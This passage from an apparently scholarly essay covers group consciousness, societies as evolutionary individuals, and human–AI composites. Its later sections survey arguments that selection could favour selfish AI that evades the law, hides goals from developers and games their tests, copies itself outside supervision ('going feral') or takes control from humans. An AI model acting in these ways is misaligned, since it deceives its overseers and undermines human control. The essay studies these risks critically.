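2. Give one set random states and measure how uncertain this makes the next state of the other set.
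3. Do the same in the other direction and add the two results.
4. Repeat this for every possible division. Φ is the result for the division where the two sets depend on each other least, after allowing for their sizes.

Suppose two switches copy each other at every step. If one is random, the other's next state is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same holds in reverse, so Φ is 2 bits. The table extends the example to four switches.

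| Arrangement of four switches | Φ of all four | Φ of the second pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each switch only reverses its own state | 0 | 0 |
| Two separate pairs, with the switches in each pair copying each other | 0 | 2 |
| The same pairs, but one switch in the first pair also responds to a switch in the second | 1 | 2 |

In the last arrangement, the linked switch turns on only when its partner and the switch in the other pair are in different states. The whole is now somewhat integrated, but less so than the second pair.

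Organisations are probably similar, since departments tend to depend more on what happens inside them than on one another. List adds that much of a group's information processing happens in individual members' heads, and that a board of directors would still function in a fairly orderly way if some of its members behaved at random. He therefore expects Φ to be far lower in a company than in a mouse's brain, and concludes that being a group agent is like "(close to) nothing".

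This is an estimate, because calculating Φ for anything as complex as a brain or a company is extremely difficult. The theory is also controversial. It can explain why the cerebral cortex seems to produce consciousness while the cerebellum, which has more neurons, does not. But Aaronson describes a possible system that would have a very high Φ but do only mechanical arithmetic, and it is hard to believe that this system would be conscious. List replies that the argument about groups needs only the weaker claim that a high Φ is necessary for much consciousness, even if not sufficient.

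In *What it might be like to be a group agent*, Kramer objects that groups could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. List allows for this in unusual cases. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China each playing the part of one neuron in a brain, and List thinks such a group might be a candidate for consciousness. List disagrees with Schwitzgebel about groups that actually exist.

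Integrated information theory also includes the exclusion postulate, under which only the system with the higher Φ is conscious when one system lies inside another. In the last arrangement of switches, the whole would not be conscious because the second pair has a higher Φ. Φ is presumably higher in a human brain than in any company, so the postulate would rule out conscious companies even if their Φ were substantial.

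Schwitzgebel rejects the exclusion postulate, which has a strange consequence. If better communications gradually raised a country's Φ to slightly above that of any citizen's brain, the country would become conscious and all its citizens would lose consciousness, even if their brains worked as before. List's estimate is a better reason to doubt that organisations are conscious, because it does not depend on the postulate.

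### Counting the whole and its members

These views differ over how to count an organisation's interests alongside those of its members. Suppose the company in Takahashi's example has 50 employees, and the pay rise increases each one's welfare by 1 but lowers the company's separate welfare, if it has any, by 10. The table leaves out shareholders and customers.

| View | Total change in welfare | Treatment of the company |
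|---|---|---|
| Only the members have welfare (Lovett and Riedener) | +50 | It adds nothing |
| The company's welfare is the sum of its members' | +50 | Adding its gain of 50 would count the same gains twice |
| The company has a separate welfare (Takahashi's preferred view) | +40 | Its loss counts as well |
| The company's welfare is fixed at zero | +50 | It affects the average but not the total |
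| The company and its members are all conscious | Unknown | Its experiences, if good or bad, count as well |
| Welfare requires consciousness, and the exclusion postulate is true | +50 | It cannot be conscious while its members are |

The exclusion postulate rules out a whole and its members both having welfare only if welfare requires consciousness. On Takahashi's weaker requirement, an unconscious company could still have welfare because its members do.

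If Schwitzgebel is right, the United States might have experiences that count in addition to those of its people. Nobody knows which events would please or hurt it, or how much. Its feelings would hardly affect the total welfare of more than 300 million people if they were no more intense than one person's, but they could outweigh everybody else's if they were intense enough.

Literal double counting happens only when the organisation's welfare is just its members' welfare and we add both. Giving organisations a separate welfare avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose three neighbours want the council to repair their road. They could form three associations of two people and one of all three, each with the repair as its goal. On the desire theory, the repair would then benefit seven subjects instead of three, although the road and the people are the same. Takahashi is inclined to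 give groups only partial moral status, which would reduce the effect but not remove it. If each association counted for a tenth of a person, founding all four would still give the neighbours' wish the weight of 3.4 people instead of three.

The Group Interest View avoids this problem because an organisation's success matters only through what it does for people. Employees who value being part of a successful company may lose something when it wastes money, so their total gain from the pay rise might be 45 instead of 50. Someone who also wants to subtract 10 for the company has to show that the company loses something beyond what its members, owners and customers lose.

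## Whether human societies have become individuals

A state can have goals without being an individual in the Darwinian sense, but some biologists think human societies are turning into such individuals, with people in the role of cells. Herbert Spencer based much of his sociology on this comparison in the nineteenth century. In *Human societal development*, Carmel (2023) looks for evidence of such a transition in 12,000 years of archaeology and history.

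### Twelve thousand years of growth

Carmel uses three measures. Size is the number of people in a polity, such as a tribe, city-state or empire. Specialisation is the number of distinct occupations. Inseparability means that individuals or small groups cannot leave, survive and have children without contact with any other society. Carmel and Ayelet Shavit had already applied these measures to multicellular organisms and insect colonies. In every transition they examined, size grew by several orders of magnitude and specialisation grew with it. Inseparability appeared early and seemed to drive the process.

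For human societies, Carmel noted when the largest polity of its time first reached a new order of magnitude.

| Time | Largest polity | People | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before settled life | Tribe made up of several bands | Hundreds | 2–4 |
| 15,000–12,000 years ago | Network of settlements in the Levant | A few thousand | Still very few |
| From about 5,800 years ago | Uruk, in Mesopotamia | 40,000, or 90,000 with its surroundings | More than 10 |
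| From about 5,100 years ago | Unified Egypt | 0.9 million | More than 60 (by about 3,900 years ago) |
| 2,500 years ago | Persian Empire | 17–35 million | |
| About 2,000 years ago | Roman Empire | Tens of millions | Several hundred |
| 1500 | China | More than 100 million | |
| 1982 to today | China | More than 1 billion | 5,412 (in the United States) |

The largest polity grew about ten-million-fold, at an uneven rate. It went from thousands of people to millions in 1,300 years, as the first cities appeared, and then took another 4,400 years to reach a billion.

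Carmel has no direct data on inseparability and infers it mainly from specialisation. Most adults in a hunter-gatherer band had most of the skills they needed, so a few of them could leave and start again. Polynesian farmers did something similar when they settled Rapa Nui (Easter Island) in the twelfth or thirteenth century. A few weavers leaving Uruk would have lacked the skills of its farmers, potters and metalworkers. Carmel therefore treats inseparability as almost complete in all city-states and nations since Uruk.

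### Complexity without individuality

The figures leave little doubt that societies have become larger and more complex, but the method exaggerates how steadily this happened. Carmel records only new highs, so the largest polity never shrinks in the data, even after a collapse. The counts of occupations also come from very different records, and job categories are finer in modern official statistics than in Egyptian texts.

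It is less clear that the measures track individuality. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, objects that inseparability shows that members depend on the whole but not that the whole can reproduce. For example, a city's bakers and plumbers may be unable to live without one another, but this does not enable the city to reproduce.

Carmel accepts that each of the three trends could occur without a transition, and describes two ways in which societies differ from bodies and colonies. First, a person can belong to several groups that overlap without one containing the other, whereas a cell belongs to one body. Second, societies have no reproductive specialisation. In the biological cases, reproductive specialisation came first, in groups of only hundreds of members, and other kinds came much later, whereas human societies developed thousands of occupations without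 it.

Carmel draws on the biologist Eva Jablonka to explain why human societies lack reproductive specialisation. Bodies evolve when some leave more offspring than others, but a society can change because its members learn to behave differently, without anyone dying or having fewer children. This explains how societies can become complex without a reproductive caste. But it also removes the main reason for calling them Darwinian individuals, because a society that changes by learning need not belong to a population of societies that reproduce.

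Carmel offers the transition as a hypothesis and makes four predictions. As societies become more complex:

- They should control their members more, which researchers might measure by counting new regulations each year.
- They should meet more of their members' basic needs. The number of government ministries might be an indirect measure.
- They should win a larger share of their conflicts with individuals, for example in court cases between a citizen and the state.
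- Their population size should depend less on the climate.

These predictions are testable, but they do not distinguish a transition from the ordinary growth of rich, well-organised states. A government with more money can hire more inspectors, build more hospitals and store more grain, whether or not its society is becoming an individual.

Nejad Kourki is most concerned about the prediction of increasing control. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, were complex without much control from above. If so, complexity does not have to reduce people's freedom. Nejad Kourki adds that the prediction could be partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe losing their freedom is a natural result of progress may stop defending it.

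### Traditions as parts of an individual

One way around the problem of reproduction is to look for the new individual in culture. Davison and Michod (2023), in *Steps to individuality in biology and culture*, suggest that early humans and their traditions merged into a "bio-cultural individual". They compare this merger with the evolution of multicellular green algae, and use chimpanzees and bonobos as a guide to what human ancestors were like before it began.

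Their main example is meat-eating between about 2.6 and 1.6 million years ago. People had to find suitable stone, make tools, obtain a carcass and butcher it. Each was a tradition that people learned from one another, and some were of little use alone. Chimpanzees combine traditions too, but on a smaller scale. Some use a strong tool to break open a termite mound and a more delicate one to take out the termites.

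Davison and Michod look for each stage of a biological transition in this history. Traditions form groups and cooperate by making each other more useful. People copy them accurately enough for whole groups to be inherited. Toolmaking would probably die out if nobody collected stone or butchered animals, so Davison and Michod suggest that its fitness may have passed to the group. However, they find no clear reproductive division of labour, in which some traditions would specialise in spreading the group and others in making it last. They also find nothing that regulates how many traditions a group contains.

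As in Michod's account of cells, dependence on the group doesn't show that the group reproduces as a unit. People can also adopt one of their neighbours' traditions without the others, whereas the cells of an alga are harder to take up separately.

Nejad Kourki's more basic objection is that traditions are more like traits than individuals. A way of hunting is something a person or group does, much as running fast is something a deer does. Davison and Michod can reply that their individual also includes the hunters. But then it needs a boundary, and they acknowledge that such boundaries are still unclear.

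### Culture as the driver of a transition

In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood propose that culture is replacing genes as the main way humans inherit useful traits, and that because people share culture, groups are becoming more important than individuals.

To explain why culture might win, they use an equation from animal breeding:

change in a trait per unit of time = *h*²*S*/*G*

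Here *h*² is the share of the trait's variation that is inherited, *S* is how far those who pass the trait on differ from the average, and *G* is the time between generations. Suppose *h*² is 0.5 and *S* is 2. With a genetic generation of 20 years, the trait changes by 0.05 a year. If people learn it from others and pass it on after one year, it changes by 1 a year, 20 times as fast. Learners can also choose to copy the most successful people, which may raise *S*.

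Waring and Wood divide the process into three stages. First, genes evolve that make people better at learning from one another. Genes and culture then evolve together, as when dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk. In the last stage, culture solves problems before genetic evolution can. Caesarean sections, for example, save women who would once have died in childbirth, and a daughter born by caesarean is more likely to need one herself. Waring and Wood think humans recently entered this stage but are far from completing the transition.

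They propose two indices to measure progress. The first is culture's share of what culture and genes together explain about people's traits. The second is the share of the variation in individual fitness that lies between groups. For example, suppose two equally large countries average one and three children per person, and the variance within each is 3. The variance between the countries is 1, so the second index is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If the number of children per person did not vary within either country, the index would be 1.

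The second index has the same limitations as the between-group term in the Price equation. It would rise if people who wanted large families all moved to the same country, even if living there had no effect on how many children they had. It also counts children rather than daughter countries, so even an index of 1 would not show that countries reproduce. Waring and Wood expect that groups will eventually control individual reproduction through medicine and rules about family size, and that this will lead to reproduction by groups. But a state could decide how many children its citizens have without producing another state.

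They developed the theory further in a 2025 article in the journal *BioScience*. According to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring asks whether your genes or the country where you live matters more for how your life goes. For many people the country probably matters more, but this is a question about welfare, which can improve even as people have fewer children. Countries with good hospitals and schools, for example, often have low birth rates. The article suggests that our descendants might become parts of societal "superorganisms", but only in the far future, if the transition is ever completed.

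### A stalled transition

In *Are we stalled part way through a major evolutionary transition*, Stearns (2007) raised the possibility that humans started such a transition and then stopped. In Waring and Wood's summary, migration makes groups genetically more alike, which leaves less for selection to act on, and trade makes groups depend on one another. Carmel also credits Stearns with arguing that culture favours cooperation less once groups are so large and interdependent that people have divided loyalties.

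Waring and Wood reply that genetic mixing need not stop a transition that culture drives. People from many places can join one society and adopt its language and laws, so groups can remain culturally distinct while their genes mix.

Stearns used the correlation between genes and culture as a sign of progress towards a transition, so in his view a fall suggests that progress has stalled. Waring and Wood expect the correlation to peak in their second stage and then fall as culture takes over. A fall therefore cannot show which view is right. Trade is a bigger problem for Waring and Wood's view than migration is, because it connects societies culturally as well as economically.

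### McShea's four reasons for doubt

McShea (2023) makes the most systematic criticism in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, which compares human societies with complex cells, bodies and colonies of animals. McShea claims only that a human transition would look very different from the others, not that it is impossible.

Selection can turn a group into an individual only if the group is already distinct. For McShea, this means that its parts are more closely connected to one another than to anything outside. Chocolates in a box become less distinct as they melt together. Human groups are similarly hard to separate, since families extend across villages and professional associations across countries. An army's chain of command does not provide the necessary nesting, because a sergeant is not part of a captain in the way a cell is part of a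 body.

One reply is that some of a person's memberships matter more than others. Someone may belong to a tennis club and a church, but usually only one state can tax them or send them to war. McShea admits that the argument relies on impressions and suggests mapping people's interactions to see which groups stand out. Small societies may have the same problem. Nejad Kourki notes that families and individuals often move between bands of hunter-gatherers, while the larger groups that share a language rarely act as units.

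According to McShea, one thing can replace another by reproducing more, growing faster or lasting longer. All three are forms of selection, but reproduction is much better at producing complex adaptations because it tests many variants at once. A plant with a hundred seedlings tests a hundred variants, whereas an empire that expands for a century tests only one. Societies sometimes split or found colonies, but they mostly spread by growing, so selection among them is less likely to produce complex adaptations.

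Waring and Wood's evidence shows that growth can still have large effects. Farming states spread around most of the world, even though the first farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them. But this process probably could not have built complex societies by itself. Nejad Kourki considers this the most important of the four reasons and reports an argument for it by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Hunter-gatherer communities had few neighbours to compete with and lasted a long time, so selection among them must have been slow, yet people adapted to new conditions fairly quickly. Learning and changes that people made to their surroundings are more likely explanations.

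**Reversible division of labour.** In the most integrated colonies, members take on a role early and keep it for life, often with a body that suits it. Human roles are much less permanent than those of colony members or of liver cells, which never become nerve cells. A firefighter, for example, can become a pianist. Human reproduction is hardly specialised, since almost any small group that includes women and men could found a new society. McShea cites work by the palaeontologist Carl Simpson which suggests that reproductive specialists must come before other specialists. Like a germ line, they help keep defective members out of new colonies, and the other members are then free to specialise.

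McShea concedes that flexible roles may be better than permanent ones. A society can retrain its weavers when machines replace them, while an ant colony has to raise new workers. The lack of reproductive specialists doesn't rule out individuality either, since an aspen has little reproductive specialisation and is still a Darwinian individual to some degree. But aspens can evolve without specialists because they can produce many new shoots that resemble them, whereas societies have neither the specialists nor such offspring.

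Units tend to lose parts and become simpler when they join a larger whole, but McShea finds no comparable loss in humans. A single-celled organism has to feed, move and defend itself, whereas an animal's skin cell gets its food from the blood and has fewer internal parts. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, and the workers of some insect species have no ovaries. Human brains have probably shrunk over the past few thousand years, but nobody knows whether this is because people rely more on society.

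McShea and Carmel seem to disagree about whether people can leave their societies. McShea says that humans are physically able to survive alone in the wild, while Carmel says that people cannot leave and that a small group from a city would lack the necessary skills. Both can be right, because skills can be learned. The city group might starve in a forest, but their children could become competent hunters if somebody taught them, whereas a liver cell could not be taught to live on its own. Waring and Wood predict that medicine will allow harmful genes to accumulate. If they are right, human dependence on society could become more physical.

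McShea concludes from these differences that human societies have either made little progress towards individuality or taken such a different route that using the same name for it may be misleading.

### Why societies have no daughters

Rainey reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether societies could form a Darwinian population. Societies differ, and one may expand and replace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. The greys' spread does not make their population a parent with daughter populations. Likewise, a society does not produce offspring societies that resemble it in the way a bee colony's offspring resemble their parent.

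Some human societies have reproduced by founding colonies. Ancient Greek cities founded new cities around the Mediterranean, and European states later founded settler colonies on other continents. These colonies often inherited their founders' language, laws and religion. However, most societies have never founded a colony, and the colonies themselves went on to absorb people and ideas from elsewhere. Over time, a former colony may owe as much to its neighbours and immigrants as to the country that founded it.

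Rainey then considers how a government or religion could force societies to reproduce, leaving ethics aside. It would have to:

1. Assign everybody to a group, ban movement between groups and allow people to have children only within their own group.
2. Set a target for the groups, such as reaching a certain size.
3. Split each group that met the target, and let the new groups replace those that failed.

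Groups would then have births and deaths, much like the bacterial communities that experimenters selected for colour. But people within each group would still differ genetically, so a daughter group might not resemble its parent. Even if it did, the cycle would depend on an outside power to enforce the rules.

The bacterial models suggest that groups can sometimes start doing for themselves what outside conditions first imposed. Rainey thinks the chance of this in human groups is negligible, because everybody would have to voluntarily follow burdensome norms that individuals could gain by breaking. He is too pessimistic about norms, since societies already use police and courts to enforce burdensome rules on their own members, and honeybee workers police one another without outside help. But enforcing taxes or military service is much easier than making a society divide on schedule and keep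 its daughter societies separate.

A reproductive caste would solve the problem of inheritance. If one woman had all the children in a group, its members would be close relatives, as in a bee colony, and everyone else would work only to support her line. Selection among such groups could gradually remove people's ability to evolve independently. Rainey calls this possibility "infinitely remote" and says that people today would find the result horrific.

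### Which tests societies pass

The table compares a modern state with a honeybee colony, the clearest case of a collective individual whose members are animals.

| Test | Honeybee colony | Modern state |
|---|---|---|
| Do members depend on the whole? | Yes | Largely, but people could learn to live without it |
| Do members divide labour? | Yes | Yes, with reversible roles |
| Does the whole limit conflict among members? | Yes, through policing | Partly, through laws and police |
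| Does it have a clear boundary? | Mostly | In law, but many ties cross it |
| Do only some members reproduce? | Yes, with few exceptions | No |
| Does a new collective start from very few members? | Yes, when judged by ancestry | Usually not |
| Does it leave daughters that resemble it? | Yes | Rarely |

States do best on the tests of integration, which is only one of Godfrey-Smith's three marks of a collective that reproduces. They mostly fail the tests of reproduction. These failures matter more than the number of tests states pass, because Lewontin's conditions require offspring that inherit their parents' differences, and trade and specialisation cannot substitute for such offspring. The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis that societies are becoming Darwinian individuals much less well than it supports Carmel's claim that they have become more complex.

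Nejad Kourki suggests that human groups may have an interest in growth even if they have none in reproduction. A state might then gain from new territory or more citizens in roughly the sense that an aspen gains from spreading across a hillside. But selection for growth has probably had little influence on how states work, so it gives them much weaker evolutionary interests than a bee colony has. The goals that a state forms through its parliament and courts are a better candidate for the national interest that politicians appeal to, because a state can be a group agent without ever reproducing.

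## How humans and AI could form a new individual

Rainey thinks a transition that joins each person to an AI system would be much easier than one that joins people to one another, because people have children but states rarely leave daughter states. The result would be a human–AI composite, meaning a human or a group of humans together with AI systems, considered as one possible unit of selection. Humans already vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so the only missing piece is a way for the AI to reach the next generation along with the genes.

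### Copying a parent's AI to a child

Rainey proposes that society enforce a rule under which everybody would have an AI device, and when people had a child, the contents of their device would be copied onto a new one for the child. The devices vary because their algorithms learn from different users. They cannot reproduce on their own, but the rule requires that they be copied, so it acts as an ecological scaffold, like the reeds that gave bacterial mats a life cycle.

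Suppose one woman's AI helps her find a partner and a cheap house near her parents, and she has three children. Another woman's AI entertains her so well that she rarely goes out, and she has none. Each child inherits a copy of the mother's AI, so the first AI leaves three copies and the second leaves none. If children who inherit the first AI also tend to have large families, Lewontin's three conditions hold for the pairs of human and AI. Because an AI's contents can spread only through its user's children, the AI and its user have the same evolutionary interest. That interest is different from the user's welfare, since the second woman may be happier than the first.

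Something like this already happens on a small scale when parents hand down phones with their apps and information still on them. Rainey points out that phones affect how people choose partners, look after their health and spend money. But children also copy apps from their friends, so the contents of a teenager's phone may have little to do with their parents' phones.

The rule would also have to specify which parent's AI a child receives. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria, because two parents' versions could compete in ways that harm the child. If each child's device instead averaged the settings of two unrelated parents' devices, the variance among devices would halve in every generation, and selection would soon have little to act on.

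Governments or religious groups could also add their own material when a device's contents pass from parent to child, for example to make people support a particular party. Rainey doubts that anyone could keep the process free of outside influence. Adding the same material to every device would also make the pairs more alike, which again reduces the variation that selection can act on.

One objection is that the same argument would apply to hammers. A good hammer can help its owner survive, hammer designs change over time, and a law could require parents to give each child a copy of their own hammer. Rainey accepts the similarity and thinks pairs of humans and other objects are worth considering too. On this view, AI differs from a hammer because it learns from its user and responds at once, which changes what the user does next. The two could therefore come to depend on each other much faster.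 Future AI might also influence how its contents reach the next generation.

This reply explains why AI is a more promising partner than a hammer, though the two differ only in degree. Learning helps the partners adapt to each other, but it can also weaken the inheritance that selection needs. An AI passed from parent to child may, after decades of learning from the child, reflect the child's life more than the parent's, whereas a hammer stays as the parent left it.

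### A global AI and the complex cell

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider a different kind of AI, spread through the world's institutions and networks, where it would advise people and mediate between them. It would learn from people, influence them and perhaps change its own code, but it would not reproduce. They suggest that economic and other competition, and not only design, could help produce such a system.

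Rainey and Hochberg base their scenario on the origin of the complex cell. The archaeon and the bacterium probably had a loose and perhaps hostile relationship at first, then came to depend on each other and finally became parts of one cell. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a similar process in which AI becomes an "informational center" that coordinates people's memory, decisions and behaviour, while humans supply energy, bodies and reproduction. They acknowledge an important difference, which is that the microbes were separate lineages, whereas humans made AI. In this respect, AI is more like farming or language.

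*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes several developments as early signs that humans and AI could form a new individual. AI already affects people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes how people behave. Those who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it increasingly hard to manage without it.

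These are mostly signs of dependence. Carmel also found dependence in human societies, and it does not by itself enable anything to reproduce. A single global system would also lack the population that natural selection needs, because a world in which one AI includes everybody contains only one composite. People who worked well with the AI might have more children than others, but this would be selection among humans in a new environment, as when dairy farming favoured adults who could digest milk.

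### Three routes

Rainey (2026) addresses this difficulty directly in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which calls a transition autogenic when a lineage produces a new component from within itself and parents then pass that component on to their offspring. The bacterial mats whose own cheats became a germ line are a partial precedent. Contagious cancers instead escape from the body and found their own lineages. AI could take any of three routes.

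| Route | What varies | What reproduces | What the next generation inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI that persists without reproducing | People, including how well they work with the AI | People only | Human genes and culture, while the AI carries on and keeps its updates |
| 2. AI lineages that pair with humans | People and AI systems | People and AI systems, each in their own way | Genes in one line and AI code in the other, and the partnership only if both go to the same descendants |
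| 3. AI inherited as part of human development | Pairs of human and AI | The pair, when the human has a child | Genes together with the parent's AI |

The global system described in the 2025 article and today's large language models both belong to the first route. Developers retrain a model and keep the improvements, which resembles the inheritance of acquired traits that the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed in. In the 2026 article, Rainey describes such an AI as a possible scaffold because it can change which people succeed, but acknowledges that the composite mostly falls short of Darwinian individuality because it never reproduces. If institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI, the case would be borderline, because human reproduction would depend on the AI but the AI would still have no offspring.

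On the second route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, and some of them form partnerships with humans. This would be an ordinary egalitarian transition, with the usual conflicts between partners. For example, an AI lineage might gain by abandoning users who bring in little money, so the partnership would need policing or a way for each side to choose its partners.

It is also unclear what counts as reproduction for something that people design. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models each AI instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power, as an individual whose offspring are the instances that continue into the next cycle. An instance can help finance its offspring by earning revenue or attracting attention. Under this definition, a company that doubled the computing power running one AI model would double that model's population.

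The third route generalizes the 2023 rule. The AI does not have to enter the human germ line, as long as some stable arrangement ensures that children receive it from their parents. Rainey's 2026 article contrasts this with a beaver's dam, which may outlast its builder and help later generations but remains part of their surroundings. An AI reliably inherited this way would be part of how the child develops. The article describes this route as the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

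The second and third routes could converge. An independent AI lineage that always went to its partners' children would be hard to distinguish from an AI that had been a family possession from the start. The article also suggests that businesses might begin to reproduce by copying their AI systems. *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, explains that the article sets out conditions for recognising such a transition and does not predict one. The institute planned to discuss the subject at a workshop in Plön, Germany, in November 2026.

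### Shared updates and slow human generations

The third route requires children's AIs to resemble their parents' AIs more than they resemble other people's. A few developers now supply the same models to enormous numbers of people and update them centrally. If each monthly update removed 1 per cent of the remaining difference between a family's AI and the average AI, about 5 per cent of the original difference would be left after 25 years, or 300 updates. Even strong selection among pairs would then have little lasting effect on the AI. Children could inherit personal memories and settings if developers left those out of the updates, but everyone would still share the same underlying model.

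Time is another obstacle. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to quickly make humans dependent on their AI, and cites the experiment with red and green bacteria as a guide. That experiment's 35 cycles took 70 days, but 35 human generations, at 25 years each, take 875 years. The roughly 7,000 generations that the simulated red and blue groups needed to return to an even mix would take humans about 175,000 years.

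The rule could turn pairs into units of selection within a generation, but selection would need far longer to change them. People can become dependent on AI within a few years by getting used to it, and engineers can design AI to suit its users. A close fit that arose in these ways would not be an adaptation of the pair, because it would not have evolved by helping pairs reproduce.

AI systems change much faster than people. With a new model every six months, there would be 50 model generations in one human generation. Suppose AIs can spread from user to user, and one version spreads 1 per cent faster than its rival in each model generation but leaves its users with 10 per cent fewer children. Over 50 model generations, the faster version grows by a factor of 1.64 relative to its rival. Because fewer children inherit it, that factor falls to 1.48, so the faster version still becomes more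 common relative to its rival even though it reduces the reproduction of the human-AI pairs.

A strict version of the rule would prevent this by banning all copying between users, much as inheritance from one parent limits competition among mitochondria. Enforcing the ban would be about as hard as stopping people from sharing software.

### Whether AI systems form Darwinian populations

The second route needs AI systems that evolve in their own right. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection is likely to act on AI systems because they can meet Lewontin's conditions. AI agents may differ in their goals and planning ability. New agents resemble earlier ones because developers modify old versions or reuse their designs and training data. More accurate or efficient agents will probably spread further.

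Hendrycks replaces inheritance with "retention", which requires successive versions to be similar but does not require anything to reproduce. Ideas evolve this way, as when parts of alchemy developed into chemistry. Retention is enough for some kinds of evolutionary change, but the second route requires more. If nobody can tell which AI is the offspring of which, it is hard to show that an AI and a human are leaving descendants together.

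Hendrycks also predicts that competition will favour selfish AI, meaning AI whose behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, regardless of its intentions. An agent instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one instructed "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better, and firms that use it will gain on firms that don't. AI generations could eventually last minutes, so such traits might accumulate very quickly.

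In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that meeting Lewontin's conditions does not make AI selfish. They draw on Godfrey-Smith's distinction between clear and marginal Darwinian populations. AI differs from the clear cases because developers borrow one another's improvements, so lines of descent mix, and because developers can plan large changes between versions. Most importantly, people decide which systems to develop and release.

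Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and differ in how many puppies they have, yet many breeds are gentle because breeders kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. An animal usually counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich think AI has so far met this standard. Something domesticated can still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

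The two sides also disagree about the effects of competition. Hendrycks expects it to push companies into giving AI more power with less oversight. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear energy became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded safety. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its developers do not fully understand how it works.

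The comparison with dogs is weakest where breeders cannot see what they are selecting. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". Hendrycks notes that an AI that merely seems useful may spread as well as one that is useful. An advanced AI may also be able to work out what its developers are testing for. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But an AI could have a reason to hide any goal its developers would remove, including one unrelated to its own survival. Their narrower claim still holds, because a single deceptive system is not a case of selfishness evolving gradually over many generations.

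Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it "went feral", meaning that systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. More recent work is largely about how close this is. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They argue that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

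In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further away than they suggest. Boudry took the same position in *Domesticated, not feral*, a July 2026 reply in the journal that published their article.

Control over reproduction may become harder to describe as AI systems do more of the design work. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that later systems will depend partly on how well earlier ones design and spread their descendants. At first, humans would still choose which lineages receive computing power. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing variants from the inheritance of learned improvements and from evolution that agents direct. A single AI lineage could involve all three, so whether AI systems form a Darwinian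 population is best treated as a matter of degree. Today's AI systems are marginal cases at most, because developers do much of the selecting and copying.

Szathmáry warns that without controls, evolvable AI could replace or at least dominate humans in a new "major transition". If AI replaced humans as grey squirrels replaced red ones, that would not be a transition in individuality, because no larger whole would contain both.

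AI could also become part of a new individual without going feral. When a young leafcutter ant queen leaves to found a nest, she carries a piece of the fungus that her colony grows for food. The ants control how the fungus grows and spreads, yet the fungus and the colony reproduce together. Domesticated AI could follow the third route in the same way, so Boudry may be right about selfish AI, but that would not count against a human–AI individual.

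### Which partner ends up in control

Even if humans controlled the AI at the start, they might not keep control. Rainey's 2026 article bases this warning on the origin of the complex cell. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Selection among complex cells favoured whatever helped the whole cell reproduce, regardless of which partner had begun the association. If AI were better placed to coordinate information, development and reproduction, humans could likewise become essential but subordinate, even though they had made the AI.

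This is a good reason not to assume that makers stay in charge. It is an inexact precedent, though, because neither microbe made the other, and nobody knows whether the bacterium started the partnership. Humans would also begin the third route with a lot of control, since they would have the children and enforce the rule. A person who can no longer navigate without a phone has lost a skill but can still vote to repeal a law. To resemble the mitochondrion, people would also have to lose the ability to leave the partnership or change its terms.

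Rainey and Hochberg add that a loss of human control would not necessarily be undesirable, since earlier transitions produced "more stable, complex, and integrated forms of life". This is little comfort, because selection among human–AI composites would favour those that left the most descendants, whether the people in them were content or miserable. Mitochondria have been extremely successful at leaving copies, but unlike people, they have no welfare to lose, as far as anyone knows. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to keep their agency by steering the process.

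### Evolutionary and cognitive individuals

A composite that evolved as a unit might still contain two separate minds. Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that many biological collectives are evolutionary individuals without being cognitive ones. Conversely, a person and an AI could come to think as one system without reproducing together. Shi describes five levels of integration.

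| Level | Relation between human and AI | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could stop using the AI without changing any habits of thought | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, but the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Each regularly affects what the other does next, in routines that last | Emerging |
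| Partial informational integration | Shared records make future behaviour depend on a joint history | Possible in some agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Both maintain and revise the same representations of events and use them in many kinds of activity | Not established |

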